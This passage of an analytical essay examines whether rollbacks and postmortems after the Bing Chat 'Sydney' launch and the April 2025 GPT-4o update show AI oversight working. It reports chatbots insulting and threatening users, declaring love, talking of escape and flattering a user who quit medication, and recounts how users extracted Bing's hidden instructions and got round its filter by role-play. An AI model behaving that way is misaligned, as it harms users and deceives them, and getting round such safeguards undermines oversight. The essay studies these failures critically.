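# Rollbacks and postmortems as evidence that AI oversight works: Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Grok

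## Rollbacks, postmortems and the claim that they show oversight working

A rollback replaces a deployed model, prompt or code version with an earlier one. A postmortem is a written account, after an incident, of what happened, why, and what will change. Software engineers have long used both, for example when an update breaks a website, and companies that run AI chatbots now use them after public failures. Some people see this as evidence that oversight of AI works, while others think the same events show that oversight failed and that the failure happened to be easy to see.

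Three episodes serve as the test cases here. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot inside its Bing search engine, code name Sydney, whose replies to some users included insults and threats, and the company soon limited the length of conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, in a way that made the answers markedly sycophantic (flattering and agreeable at the expense of truth or of the user's good), and withdrew the update within days. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X before xAI reined it in. Each company published an explanation. (Strictly, Microsoft's step was not a rollback, since the chatbot stayed in service with new limits on it.)

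The pattern goes back at least to March 2016, when Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. A coordinated group of users steered it into abusive posts, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day of its release and apologised. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) admitted "a critical oversight" and said that good AI work means iterating "with many people and often in public forums".

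### How developers train, test and change a chatbot

A language model is first trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts of the GPT-4o update, describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each response, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

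The reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's written rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. Users can like a wrong answer, so the relative weight of the signals matters as much as which signals are included. A change in those weights can be enough to make a model flatter users, even if nobody wrote an instruction to do so. An update also tends to combine many small changes that engineers tested one by one, and the combination can behave in ways that no single change did. OpenAI suspects that roughly this happened with GPT-4o.

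A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message, and the model processes both together. A company can change it in an evening because doing so only requires editing text, not retraining the model. The underlying model stays the same, so a new instruction can counteract a tendency from post-training but does not remove it.

Before an update goes out, the developer tests it. At OpenAI in the spring of 2025 this meant, in outline:

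- offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts, for mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness;
- spot checks, in which experienced employees spend a long time talking with the new model (OpenAI staff call these "vibe checks");
- safety evaluations, to which the company adds, for its most capable models, tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, where people attack the system on purpose to find its weak points;
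- A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

Only some of these tests were launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result could stop the release by itself. According to OpenAI, the blocking safety evaluations dealt mostly with "direct harms performed by a malicious user". The company also measured hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception, but more to track overall progress than to block a launch. A model could therefore be bad for a well-meaning user and still pass every test that could formally block its release.

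Hosting makes quick reversal possible. A person who uses ChatGPT through OpenAI's website has no copy of the model, and their messages go to servers on which OpenAI runs it. The developer can therefore edit the system prompt or swap the model once, and the change reaches everyone. OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o took around 24 hours, which the company attributes to the need to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) already presented hosting as a safety measure, because it lets the company monitor misuse and act on it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up this control, because anyone can download them and later corrections don't reach the copies. A fast rollback thus depends partly on skill and partly on the company's earlier decision about how to distribute the model.

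### The four jobs of oversight

Oversight means the whole set of safeguards and the people who run them. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep control of AI with the ordinary tools of engineering and regulation. It lists many such tools, including audits before release and at intervals afterwards, monitoring that calls in a human when a system departs from expected behaviour, fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold. It helps to sort these tools into four jobs (prevention, detection, correction and learning), because "the safeguards worked" is a different claim for each.

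Oversight works as prevention when a failure never reaches the public. This success is hard to observe from outside because companies seldom announce the bad models they didn't release. A public failure shows that prevention failed in that case, even if other parts of oversight worked.

Detection works if the developer recognises the failure soon after it starts. The natural measure is the time between the two, called the detection lag. How the developer found out also matters, because quick detection is evidence about a company's monitoring only if that monitoring raised the alarm, and not if the company learned of the problem from a newspaper.

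A rollback is meant to correct a fault, and here "worked" means that the harm stopped. People usually measure correction by its speed, which depends on the starting point. If a fault was present at release, users are exposed to it for the time the developer takes to detect it plus the time the fix takes. A developer that needs six weeks to notice a fault and one hour to remove it can truthfully report a one-hour fix, even though its users had the fault for six weeks and an hour. It also matters whether the fix removed the fault or only its most visible symptom.

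Learning is the slowest of the four. It has worked if the developer changes its training, tests and release rules, and the same kind of failure does not recur. A postmortem is part of learning, but when it is published, most of what it says about the future is still a promise.

Much of the disagreement about rollbacks arises because some people are judging whether oversight corrects failures and others whether it prevents them. The first group admires a 24-hour reversal, while the second is appalled that it was necessary.

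### The favourable reading

The argument that these episodes are successes starts with the limits of testing. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," OpenAI wrote in April 2023, two months after the Bing episode. Developers can test only the situations they think of, and a large public will bring others. *AI as Normal Technology* says that the developers of Bing Chat evidently did not anticipate conversations of more than a handful of turns. Similarly, OpenAI says that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen even a year earlier. OpenAI made the general point most recently in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which says that test conditions never perfectly match real use and no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so testing before release has to be combined with close monitoring and "the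 ability to pause or roll back when needed".

If that is right, nobody can wait to release a system until tests have found every fault. Developers can only choose whether to meet the remaining faults now, in systems that can do limited damage, or later, in stronger ones. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for meeting them early. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to avoid the world having only "one shot to get it right", so it proposed to release weaker systems first and learn from them in "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". This policy is called iterative deployment.

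OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the assumption behind this claim, which is that AI progress is continuous. If AGI arrived in one jump, today's systems would be useful mainly for practice, and it would make sense to treat them with more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release. If progress is continuous, each system is the best available source of information about the next one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, calls the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced and describes iterative deployment as "one of the most important things we've figured out". He promises that the company "will learn quickly and course-correct", but not that it will avoid errors.

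On this view, a rollback is the policy in operation. OpenAI compares its defences to those in aviation and nuclear power, where engineers stack several layers so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Tests are one layer and monitoring after release is another. In the GPT-4o case, the tests missed the fault and later layers stopped it. The harm was also modest. *AI as Normal Technology* counts Bing Chat among failures that look extremely obvious in hindsight, but adds that the application was not highly consequential, which makes it a good place for a company to learn if it has to learn somewhere. The postmortem then lets others learn from one company's mistake. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, criticised OpenAI for trusting its metrics over its testers but called the new precautions sensible. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little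 weird* gave a similar defence of the Bing launch alongside the charge of recklessness, suggesting that perhaps large models can benefit society only if companies develop them together with society.

Careful versions of the argument include conditions. In 2023 OpenAI described releasing its systems to "a steadily broadening group of people", and in 2026 it recommended limited, monitored use before expanding access. OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, and Altman says iterative deployment is not meant to be the company's only safety strategy. In its strongest form, then, the argument is about small steps that are monitored and can still be reversed.

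### The unfavourable reading

The critics start from prevention. They can grant that some faults appear only in real use and still deny that these faults were of that sort. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found it "bewildering" that Microsoft had not caught the more obvious flaws "before they became headlines". Testers in India had complained on a Microsoft forum months earlier, and she was ready to forgive executives for missing a few forum posts. But they should have known, she argued, that chatbots tend to go off the rails, especially when users provoke them, as Microsoft's own Tay had done in 2016. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, is harsher about OpenAI. Sycophancy was among the likeliest ways for such a model to fail and "not that hard to make a test for", yet the company had no such test and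 went ahead despite the misgivings of its own experts. He calls the process "close to a five alarm fire". Steven Adler, who has built tests of this general kind himself, says much the same in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*: OpenAI had not run the right tests, and so did not know that its model was breaking the company's own goals. (Adler also wonders whether preventing misbehaviour might be far harder than anyone can currently manage, a worry that an advocate of iterative deployment could share.)

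The public noticed these failures because the outputs were bizarre. When a search engine tells a user he is "irrelevant and doomed", or an assistant applauds a terrible plan, an ordinary user can recognise the fault from one or a few outputs and share a screenshot. A quieter failure shows only in aggregate, in private conversations or in logs, so it produces no such screenshots. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* makes a more general argument. Engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, and this works "so long as we can see the problems". Wentworth is writing about human extinction, and he concludes that people who want to reduce that risk should concentrate on the cases where this process fails. His argument also applies to chatbots, because a record of visible faults that were quickly repaired covers only cases in which developers could see the problem.

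Another complaint concerns incentives. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the company's statement on safety and alignment subtly favoured release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Confidence in rollbacks would add to that bias, since a company that expects to be able to undo a mistake has less reason to delay a launch because a tester is uneasy. Altman has said that gradual iterative deployment is the best way to address safety issues, and a writer in an opinion piece for The Hill asked how repeated release would address them. The obvious answer is that the company learns from each release, but that works only if the lessons change the next one. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that they do. He thanks OpenAI at some length for its disclosures, but observes in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that the company never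 commits to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. He thinks it has only partly fixed the flaws in its approach to testing. He also disagrees with the broader policy, and in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he praises the company's clarity but rejects several of its key assumptions.

### What each reading leads one to expect

Both sides agree that the companies released faulty chatbots and then acted quickly. They disagree on what this implies about other failures, including those the press did not report.

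| | If the favourable reading is right | If the unfavourable reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices first | The developer, through its monitoring or through user reports that it collects and acts on | Users and journalists, from outputs strange enough to share; the developer moves after the publicity |
| How quiet failures fare | The developer finds them too, perhaps more slowly, in logs and aggregate data | They last for months, and come to light through outsiders or by accident |
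| Whether similar failures recur | Rarely, because each failure becomes a test that later versions must pass | Often, because the fix removed the symptom and left the release process much as it was |

The rows differ in how well they separate the readings. On the first, an advocate of iterative deployment can fairly say that users are part of the feedback loop, so public complaints show the system working. That position is harder to defend where complaints arrived early and nobody acted on them. The second row separates the readings most sharply but is the hardest to check, because quiet failures that nobody has found leave no public record. The third depends on what counts as "similar". Flattery and antisemitic posts have little in common as outputs, but two companies could produce them for the same reason, for instance by releasing a change that no launch-blocking test covered.

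## Bing Chat: complaints in 2022, launch and chat limits in 2023

### A complaint from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India started a thread on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". The user, who posted as Deepa Gupta, had been trying a chat feature in Bing. After Gupta compared it unfavourably with Sophia, a humanoid robot, its replies turned abusive. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes several of them. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it answered that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". It answered a threat to share screenshots with "You are either delusional or paranoid." According to Bloomberg, when asked how to give feedback, it gave an answer that included the words "I am perfect and superior."

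The reaction of Microsoft's staff is better evidence of how the company handles complaints than the chatbot's own statements, which are no more reliable on this subject than on any other. A support agent replied that she wasn't quite sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about a Bing issue. Matsakis reported that another user wrote that the bot needed to be removed or completely fixed. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* adds that more users shared their own experiences in the thread, and that some reproduced the smiling emoji that Bing Chat put after most of its replies.

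The thread looks genuine, although Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, at first took it for a hoax. Mollman's magazine, Fortune, could not independently confirm the replies, but Digital Trends checked the edit history and found that nobody had revised the question or the answers since their original dates. A forger would have had to invent in November a style of output that the wider public first saw in February. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) notes that the forum has since gone offline but that an archived copy survives. In Microsoft's defence, Gupta grew aggressive too, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

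Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston said the company began testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020, on what she called "earlier models". Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*, which draws on reporting by The Verge, describes Sydney as the result of a decision to replace separate bots for different websites with a single one. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI showed Microsoft an unreleased model. Jordi Ribas, the vice-president in charge of search and AI, said it inspired Microsoft to explore bringing GPT's abilities into Bing. That work led to Prometheus, a system that combined the next generation of GPT with current search results. By November 2022, "Sydney" could therefore have meant either an older model or an early version of what Microsoft launched in February, and it is still hard to say which one Gupta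 was talking to.

### The launch and the two-hour conversations

Microsoft introduced the new Bing to a limited number of people on 7 February 2023, and testers in more than 169 countries were soon using it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had prepared by studying the potential harms together and building their own systems to measure them. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023), an account of the product's "responsible AI" measures, describes one of the main safeguards, called grounding. When a user is looking for information, Bing bases its answer on high-ranking web pages and links to them. Grounding helps prevent invented facts, but it does much less when a user asks the chatbot about its feelings, because there are no search results to base the answer on.

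Early reviews were enthusiastic, but within days users were publishing strange exchanges with the chatbot. In one widely shared exchange, it insisted that the year was 2022 and that a film already in cinemas had not come out. On 14 February Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, posted its reply to him: "My rules are more important than not harming you."

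Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce such outputs but at first failed, even with the same prompts. He then asked five questions about von Hagen and got mild answers. In his sixth prompt, he told the chatbot to pretend that its rules did not apply and to describe how it would retaliate. Several paragraphs about revenge appeared, but before he could take a screenshot, a notice that the chatbot could not discuss the topic replaced them. Microsoft had evidently installed a safeguard that removed some answers after the model had written them, but it acted too late to stop Thompson from reading this one. He later got around the restriction by asking about an imaginary AI that was Sydney's opposite, and continued for about two hours. The output in his last exchange included the statements that he was a bad person and that the chatbot would report him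 to the developers.

The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Over about two hours, the chatbot's replies included statements that its name was Sydney, that it loved Roose and that he was not happily married, as well as talk of escaping the search engine. The newspaper put the exchange on its front page, and any reader could see at once that the chatbot had failed.

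Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he was glad the conversation was happening in the open, because such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

### What Microsoft said it had learned in a week

Microsoft first publicly explained Bing's behavior in *The new Bing & Edge*, published a little over a week after the launch. The company had found that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or outside the intended tone. Microsoft offered two mechanisms to explain this.

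The first was that the model can lose track of which question it is answering in a very long session. A chat model processes the conversation so far along with each new message, so the latest question is one of a growing number in its input. Microsoft thought it might add a tool to let users clear this context and start again.

The other mechanism was imitation. The model at times "tries to respond or reflect in the tone" of the user's requests. This fits how language models work, since a model trained to continue text will tend to continue a quarrel. Thompson had noticed a related effect as a user. Whenever one of his questions triggered a web search, the chatbot tended to return to its ordinary Bing manner, apparently because its most recent answer strongly influenced the next. Microsoft said it was looking at giving users finer control, and added that most people would not run into the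 problem because it took a lot of prompting.

Both mechanisms are plausible explanations of how a conversation drifts, but they do little to explain why Bing Chat drifted towards threats and declarations of love. ChatGPT also held long conversations and had an estimated 100 million users by then, but it had not become notorious for either. The figure of 15 questions is also too reassuring, because Thompson's deleted answer about revenge came at the sixth question, though he was steering the conversation.

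The same post reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-powered answers were a "thumbs up". (Bloomberg reported 77%, but 71% is Microsoft's own number.) Search Engine Land's *Microsoft*, a trade-press article on the post, took the rating to be about results in the search interface, and Microsoft's wording also refers to answers, not whole conversations. An approval rate can show that people like a product, but rare bad answers hardly affect it, so it would have been a poor way to detect them even if it had covered the chat. Suppose that one answer in 500 is menacing, and that everyone who receives one clicks "thumbs down" instead of "thumbs up". The approval rate would fall by a fifth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice.

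The post's broadest claim was that Microsoft had to build the product in the open with its users, because "this can't be done solely in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, also told Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as an example of how companies test products "in the wild" when, it argues, they should make them safe first.

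The forum thread doesn't fully support either side of this claim. Gupta was a member of the public using a trial feature, so the thread doesn't show that Microsoft's laboratory could have found the fault, and to that extent Scott's remark stands. But it does show that finding the fault didn't require a launch in 169 countries, because a small trial had already produced abusive replies and a user had reported them on Microsoft's own website. Iterative deployment is supposed to expose faults this way, but it also requires somebody to read the complaints. Digital Trends also pointed to a mismatch in the first-week post, which described "social entertainment" as a new use of chat that Microsoft had not fully envisioned. Gupta had used Sydney for something close to that in November, with the same result.

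### The turn limits

Within days Microsoft went beyond the tools it had suggested and limited users to five turns per session and fifty per day. A turn is one message from the user and the reply to it. Ribas wrote about the limits on 21 February, so they took effect no more than two weeks after the launch. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six and added a counter under each reply, explaining that users might find it hard to anticipate when they would have to start a new topic. It later allowed ten turns per session and 120 per day.

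Under the limits, each new session started without the earlier text, so the model had no long quarrel or courtship to continue. If Microsoft was right about the two mechanisms, this removed most of the conditions under which the bad outputs appeared. Unlike a rollback, the limits did not change what the model would write under those conditions, so each increase in the limit restored some of the risk. For example, a limit of five turns would have blocked Thompson's question about revenge, but a limit of six would have allowed it.

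Microsoft also changed the chatbot to reply that it preferred not to continue the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. A new setting let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" answers. The Bing team also reported that it had improved behaviours that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial" or that constrained them unnecessarily. That sounds like a change to the model's behaviour and not just to the length of chats, but the team did not say whether it had retrained the model or rewritten its instructions.

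Smith gave the fullest defence of the response in a 60 Minutes interview broadcast on 5 March 2023 and transcribed in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. When the interviewer, Lesley Stahl, suggested that the chatbot appeared to have no guardrails, Smith replied that it had jumped them after two hours of a kind of prompting that Microsoft "did not anticipate", and that this was no longer possible by the next evening. "We were able to fix the problem in 24 hours," he said, and he asked how many problems in life people can fix in less than a day. He compared the process to driving, where people slow down when they meet a new challenge, build guardrails and then speed up again. He did not think that Microsoft had introduced the chatbot too soon.

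This defence has considerable merit. Microsoft had restricted access to a preview, the people who got the worst outputs were often looking for them, and the company accepted a duller product to stop the problem. Stahl, who had tried the chatbot before and after, complained that it was no longer fun. Leaving the chatbot up could also be the proportionate choice. Despite her criticism, Matsakis did not think companies had to take down a chatbot whenever it misbehaved.

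But the 24 hours run only from Roose's conversation or its publication (Smith's wording leaves this open) to the evening when Microsoft blocked conversations of that kind. By then, users had been exposed for up to two weeks since the launch, and about three months had passed since Gupta's complaint, which came eleven weeks before the launch. If "fix" means that the chatbot could again hold a long conversation safely, the work had only started. Warren wrote in June 2023, in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, that it had taken months to get the chatbot back to a point where a user could have a long exchange without an unexpected outburst.

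That difference may stem partly from how the two companies worked together. Microsoft licensed the technology from OpenAI, and only a few teams inside Microsoft had access to the model's code and weights, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in the Lokmat Times. Most of the company could put limits around the model but could not examine it. This explanation remains a guess, because it is not clear whether the Bing team had access.

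### Who knew before February

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, answered critics on Twitter on Sunday 19 February, after Microsoft had limited chats but before anyone had publicised the forum thread. He wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining" and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day, Ben Schmidt, an information designer at Nomic, posted a link to Gupta's thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

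Parakhin's first statement was a claim about monitoring, and probably an honest one. His team had evidently looked at feedback from the trials and found nothing alarming. If so, the complaints, though posted on a Microsoft website under an unmistakable title, did not reach the people deciding whether the product was ready. The support agent's puzzled reply suggests why, since an agent who does not know that the company is testing a chatbot cannot pass a complaint about it to the right team. One thread is also easy to miss in a trial that ran for a year or more in several countries, but this excuses Parakhin less because the fault was not subtle.

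Bloomberg, however, reported that Microsoft had "spent months tuning Bing chatbot models" to fix aggressive or disturbing responses going back to November. If so, someone at Microsoft had noticed the problem and was working on it well before the launch. The two accounts cannot both be the whole truth unless the engineers doing the tuning never told the executive responsible for the product.

Bloomberg's version may rest on a general statement from Microsoft. The article quotes only one Microsoft statement about the earlier tests, which the company also gave to Digital Trends and, as Futurism's *Beta Busted* records, to Futurism. It says that insights from those tests "have helped to inform our work with the new Bing preview" and that Microsoft continues to tune its techniques, but it does not mention hostile replies. Bloomberg may have had other evidence. If it did not, the months of targeted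 tuning it describes could be a generous reading of that statement. Neither version supports the claim that detection worked. By Parakhin's account, Microsoft failed to detect the fault before the launch, while by Bloomberg's it detected the fault, failed to correct it and launched anyway. Microsoft also disclosed the Indian trials only after outsiders had found the thread.

In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing. According to Warren's summary of the report, the OpenAI team pointed to the risks of rushing to release a chatbot built on an unreleased version of the model, and said that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead. The report also described Microsoft executives as anxious about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had told them about only a few weeks before its release.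 If the report is right, the warning weakens Smith's statement that Microsoft had not anticipated such conversations, but doesn't refute it, because a general caution about strange answers is much less specific than a forecast that the chatbot would tell a columnist to leave his wife. Still, a company that has received such a caution has a reason to look harder at its trial feedback and to set a limit on conversations before the launch, since a limit has little downside and can be lifted later.

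### The test in India and the safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board for decisions of this kind. According to Microsoft, the companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. If a model crosses a threshold, the board reviews it before its first release or before a company deploys it in another product. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed.

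In June 2024 The New York Times published a different account, which the NZ Herald republished. It came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division who had resigned that April. He said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing in India a new version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. People told him that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. The board then learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

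Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw flatly contradicted him, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. (It is unclear why a predecessor would have been at work in early 2023 if the board's processes dated from 2021, though the companies may have changed the board's name or membership.) Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it, so a reader in June 2024 could reasonably have set the story aside.

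Microsoft has since withdrawn the denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the summary, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

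Shaw denied the GPT-4 test on Microsoft's behalf in June 2024, and the company had confirmed it by April 2026, but when it did so is less certain. Madhyamam writes that Microsoft confirmed the test after The New Yorker's article appeared, which would put the confirmation in April 2026. But Madhyamam is summarizing another publication's work, and may have blurred whether the article prompted the confirmation or reported an existing one. Other details are also in dispute. Madhyamam's summary says that OpenAI advised against the test, then says a few lines later that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations about Altman's silence.

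The confirmation does not settle which model wrote the replies that Gupta posted. Several facts suggest an early GPT-4. OpenAI had shown Microsoft the new model that summer, the Indian test took place the same year, and the replies closely resemble those of February in their repetitive sentences and emoji. Kokotajlo's account also includes reports of strange behaviour towards users during the test. But Microsoft has consistently said that Sydney ran on "earlier models", and a company can run several versions of a feature in one country at the same time, so a test of GPT-4 in India need not have included Gupta. The resemblance is the best evidence, and on balance it makes it more likely than not that the February model, or a close relative, wrote these replies.

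If it was the same model, Microsoft had seen its exact February problem eleven weeks in advance, in a test that its own safety procedure should have covered. If it was an older one, Microsoft can say that it had replaced the faulty component. But then two different models had produced nearly the same abuse under the same code name, which would suggest a shared cause, perhaps the instructions that defined the Sydney character. Testing the new model with a few dozen deliberately irritating conversations would have been an easy way to check for the old fault.

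## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training, review, release and withdrawal

One Microsoft executive said his team had missed an early complaint about Sydney on a support forum. The people deciding whether to launch OpenAI's April 2025 update, however, knew that the company's own expert testers had warned about it. They went ahead, withdrew the update within five days, and on 2 May OpenAI published a long explanation of the mistake. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, later added detail about how the company made the decision.

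### How the training changed

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped tip the model towards sycophancy when combined with the others.

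The best-documented of these changes is a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The signal was a reasonable addition, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an agreeable answer over a better one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not disclose what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal had.

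An invented example shows how such a shift can work. Suppose a user asks about a plan to put their savings into a hopeless business, and the model can answer candidly or flatter them. The candid answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal, and the flattering one scores 0.6. On the thumbs signal they score 0.5 and 0.95, because people enjoy praise. The total reward is *w* times the primary score plus (1 − *w*) times the thumbs score, where *w* is the weight on the primary signal.

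| Weight on the primary signal (*w*) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (old recipe) | 0.86 | 0.635 | Candid |
| 0.7 (either change alone) | 0.78 | 0.705 | Candid |
| 0.5 (both changes together) | 0.70 | 0.775 | Flattering |

The preference flips when *w* falls below 0.6. Now imagine two engineers, each with a change that lowers *w* by 0.2. Each tests the change alone, finds that the candid answer still wins, and reports that all is well. When the company merges the two changes, the flattering answer wins, although neither signal scores any answer differently than before. Reinforcement learning then repeats this comparison over a great many prompts, so even a small margin can turn into a strong habit. (New memory features or fresher data wouldn't literally act as a weight, so the example shows only how two harmless changes can combine into a harmful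 one.)

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specialises in post-training, suspects in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and used its predictions as a reward. Textbook reward models learn from people's choices between two answers, whereas a click rates a single answer. Lambert thinks the new reward was too easy to over-optimise, meaning that training found ways to raise the score without making the answers better. He infers this from OpenAI's hints, but it fits the company's account. Users who click are rating answers to their own prompts, and Lambert also passes on a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

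It is less clear whether using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way was new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be doing so for the first time, having collected the data for years. But OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post of 29 April, that it generally teaches its models with this feedback. Perhaps the clicks had previously influenced training less directly, for example by helping staff choose which answers to train on.

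Memory may also have contributed to the sycophancy. ChatGPT can store facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations, and Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* notes that OpenAI had launched memory across chats shortly before the April update. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. A plausible reason is that a model with a record of someone's projects and grievances has more to agree with. These effects are hard to test for because, as Lambert points out, OpenAI would need to invent users with realistic histories, and no set of invented users could cover everyone.

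### What each check found

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of the version later released to the public, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

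The offline evaluations, especially those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good", in OpenAI's words. The company later concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

The launch-blocking safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and had little to do with flattery. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health, but did not report the update's results on these tests. The released model later congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. One possible explanation is that such tests consist mainly of questions, whereas that user announced a decision without asking anything.

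No deployment test measured sycophancy. This omission is the hardest to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that OpenAI's own Model Spec contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, cites an Anthropic study from that year, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's judgements of answers) does not remove sycophancy and may encourage it.

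The A/B test measured the right population, ordinary users, but it was a poor check for this fault because its metrics included the same clicks that now served as a reward signal. Training had already pushed the model towards answers that earn clicks, and choosing the most popular of several candidates selected for likeability again. A good result was therefore close to guaranteed and gave OpenAI little new information.

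OpenAI wrote that some of the testers who talked with the model at length had indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. It also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH too prone to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Their account and OpenAI's could both be literally true if the Slack discussion did not count as formal testing. But OpenAI's version suggests a vague unease, while the employees describe people who had already identified the problem as sycophancy.

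### Why OpenAI released it

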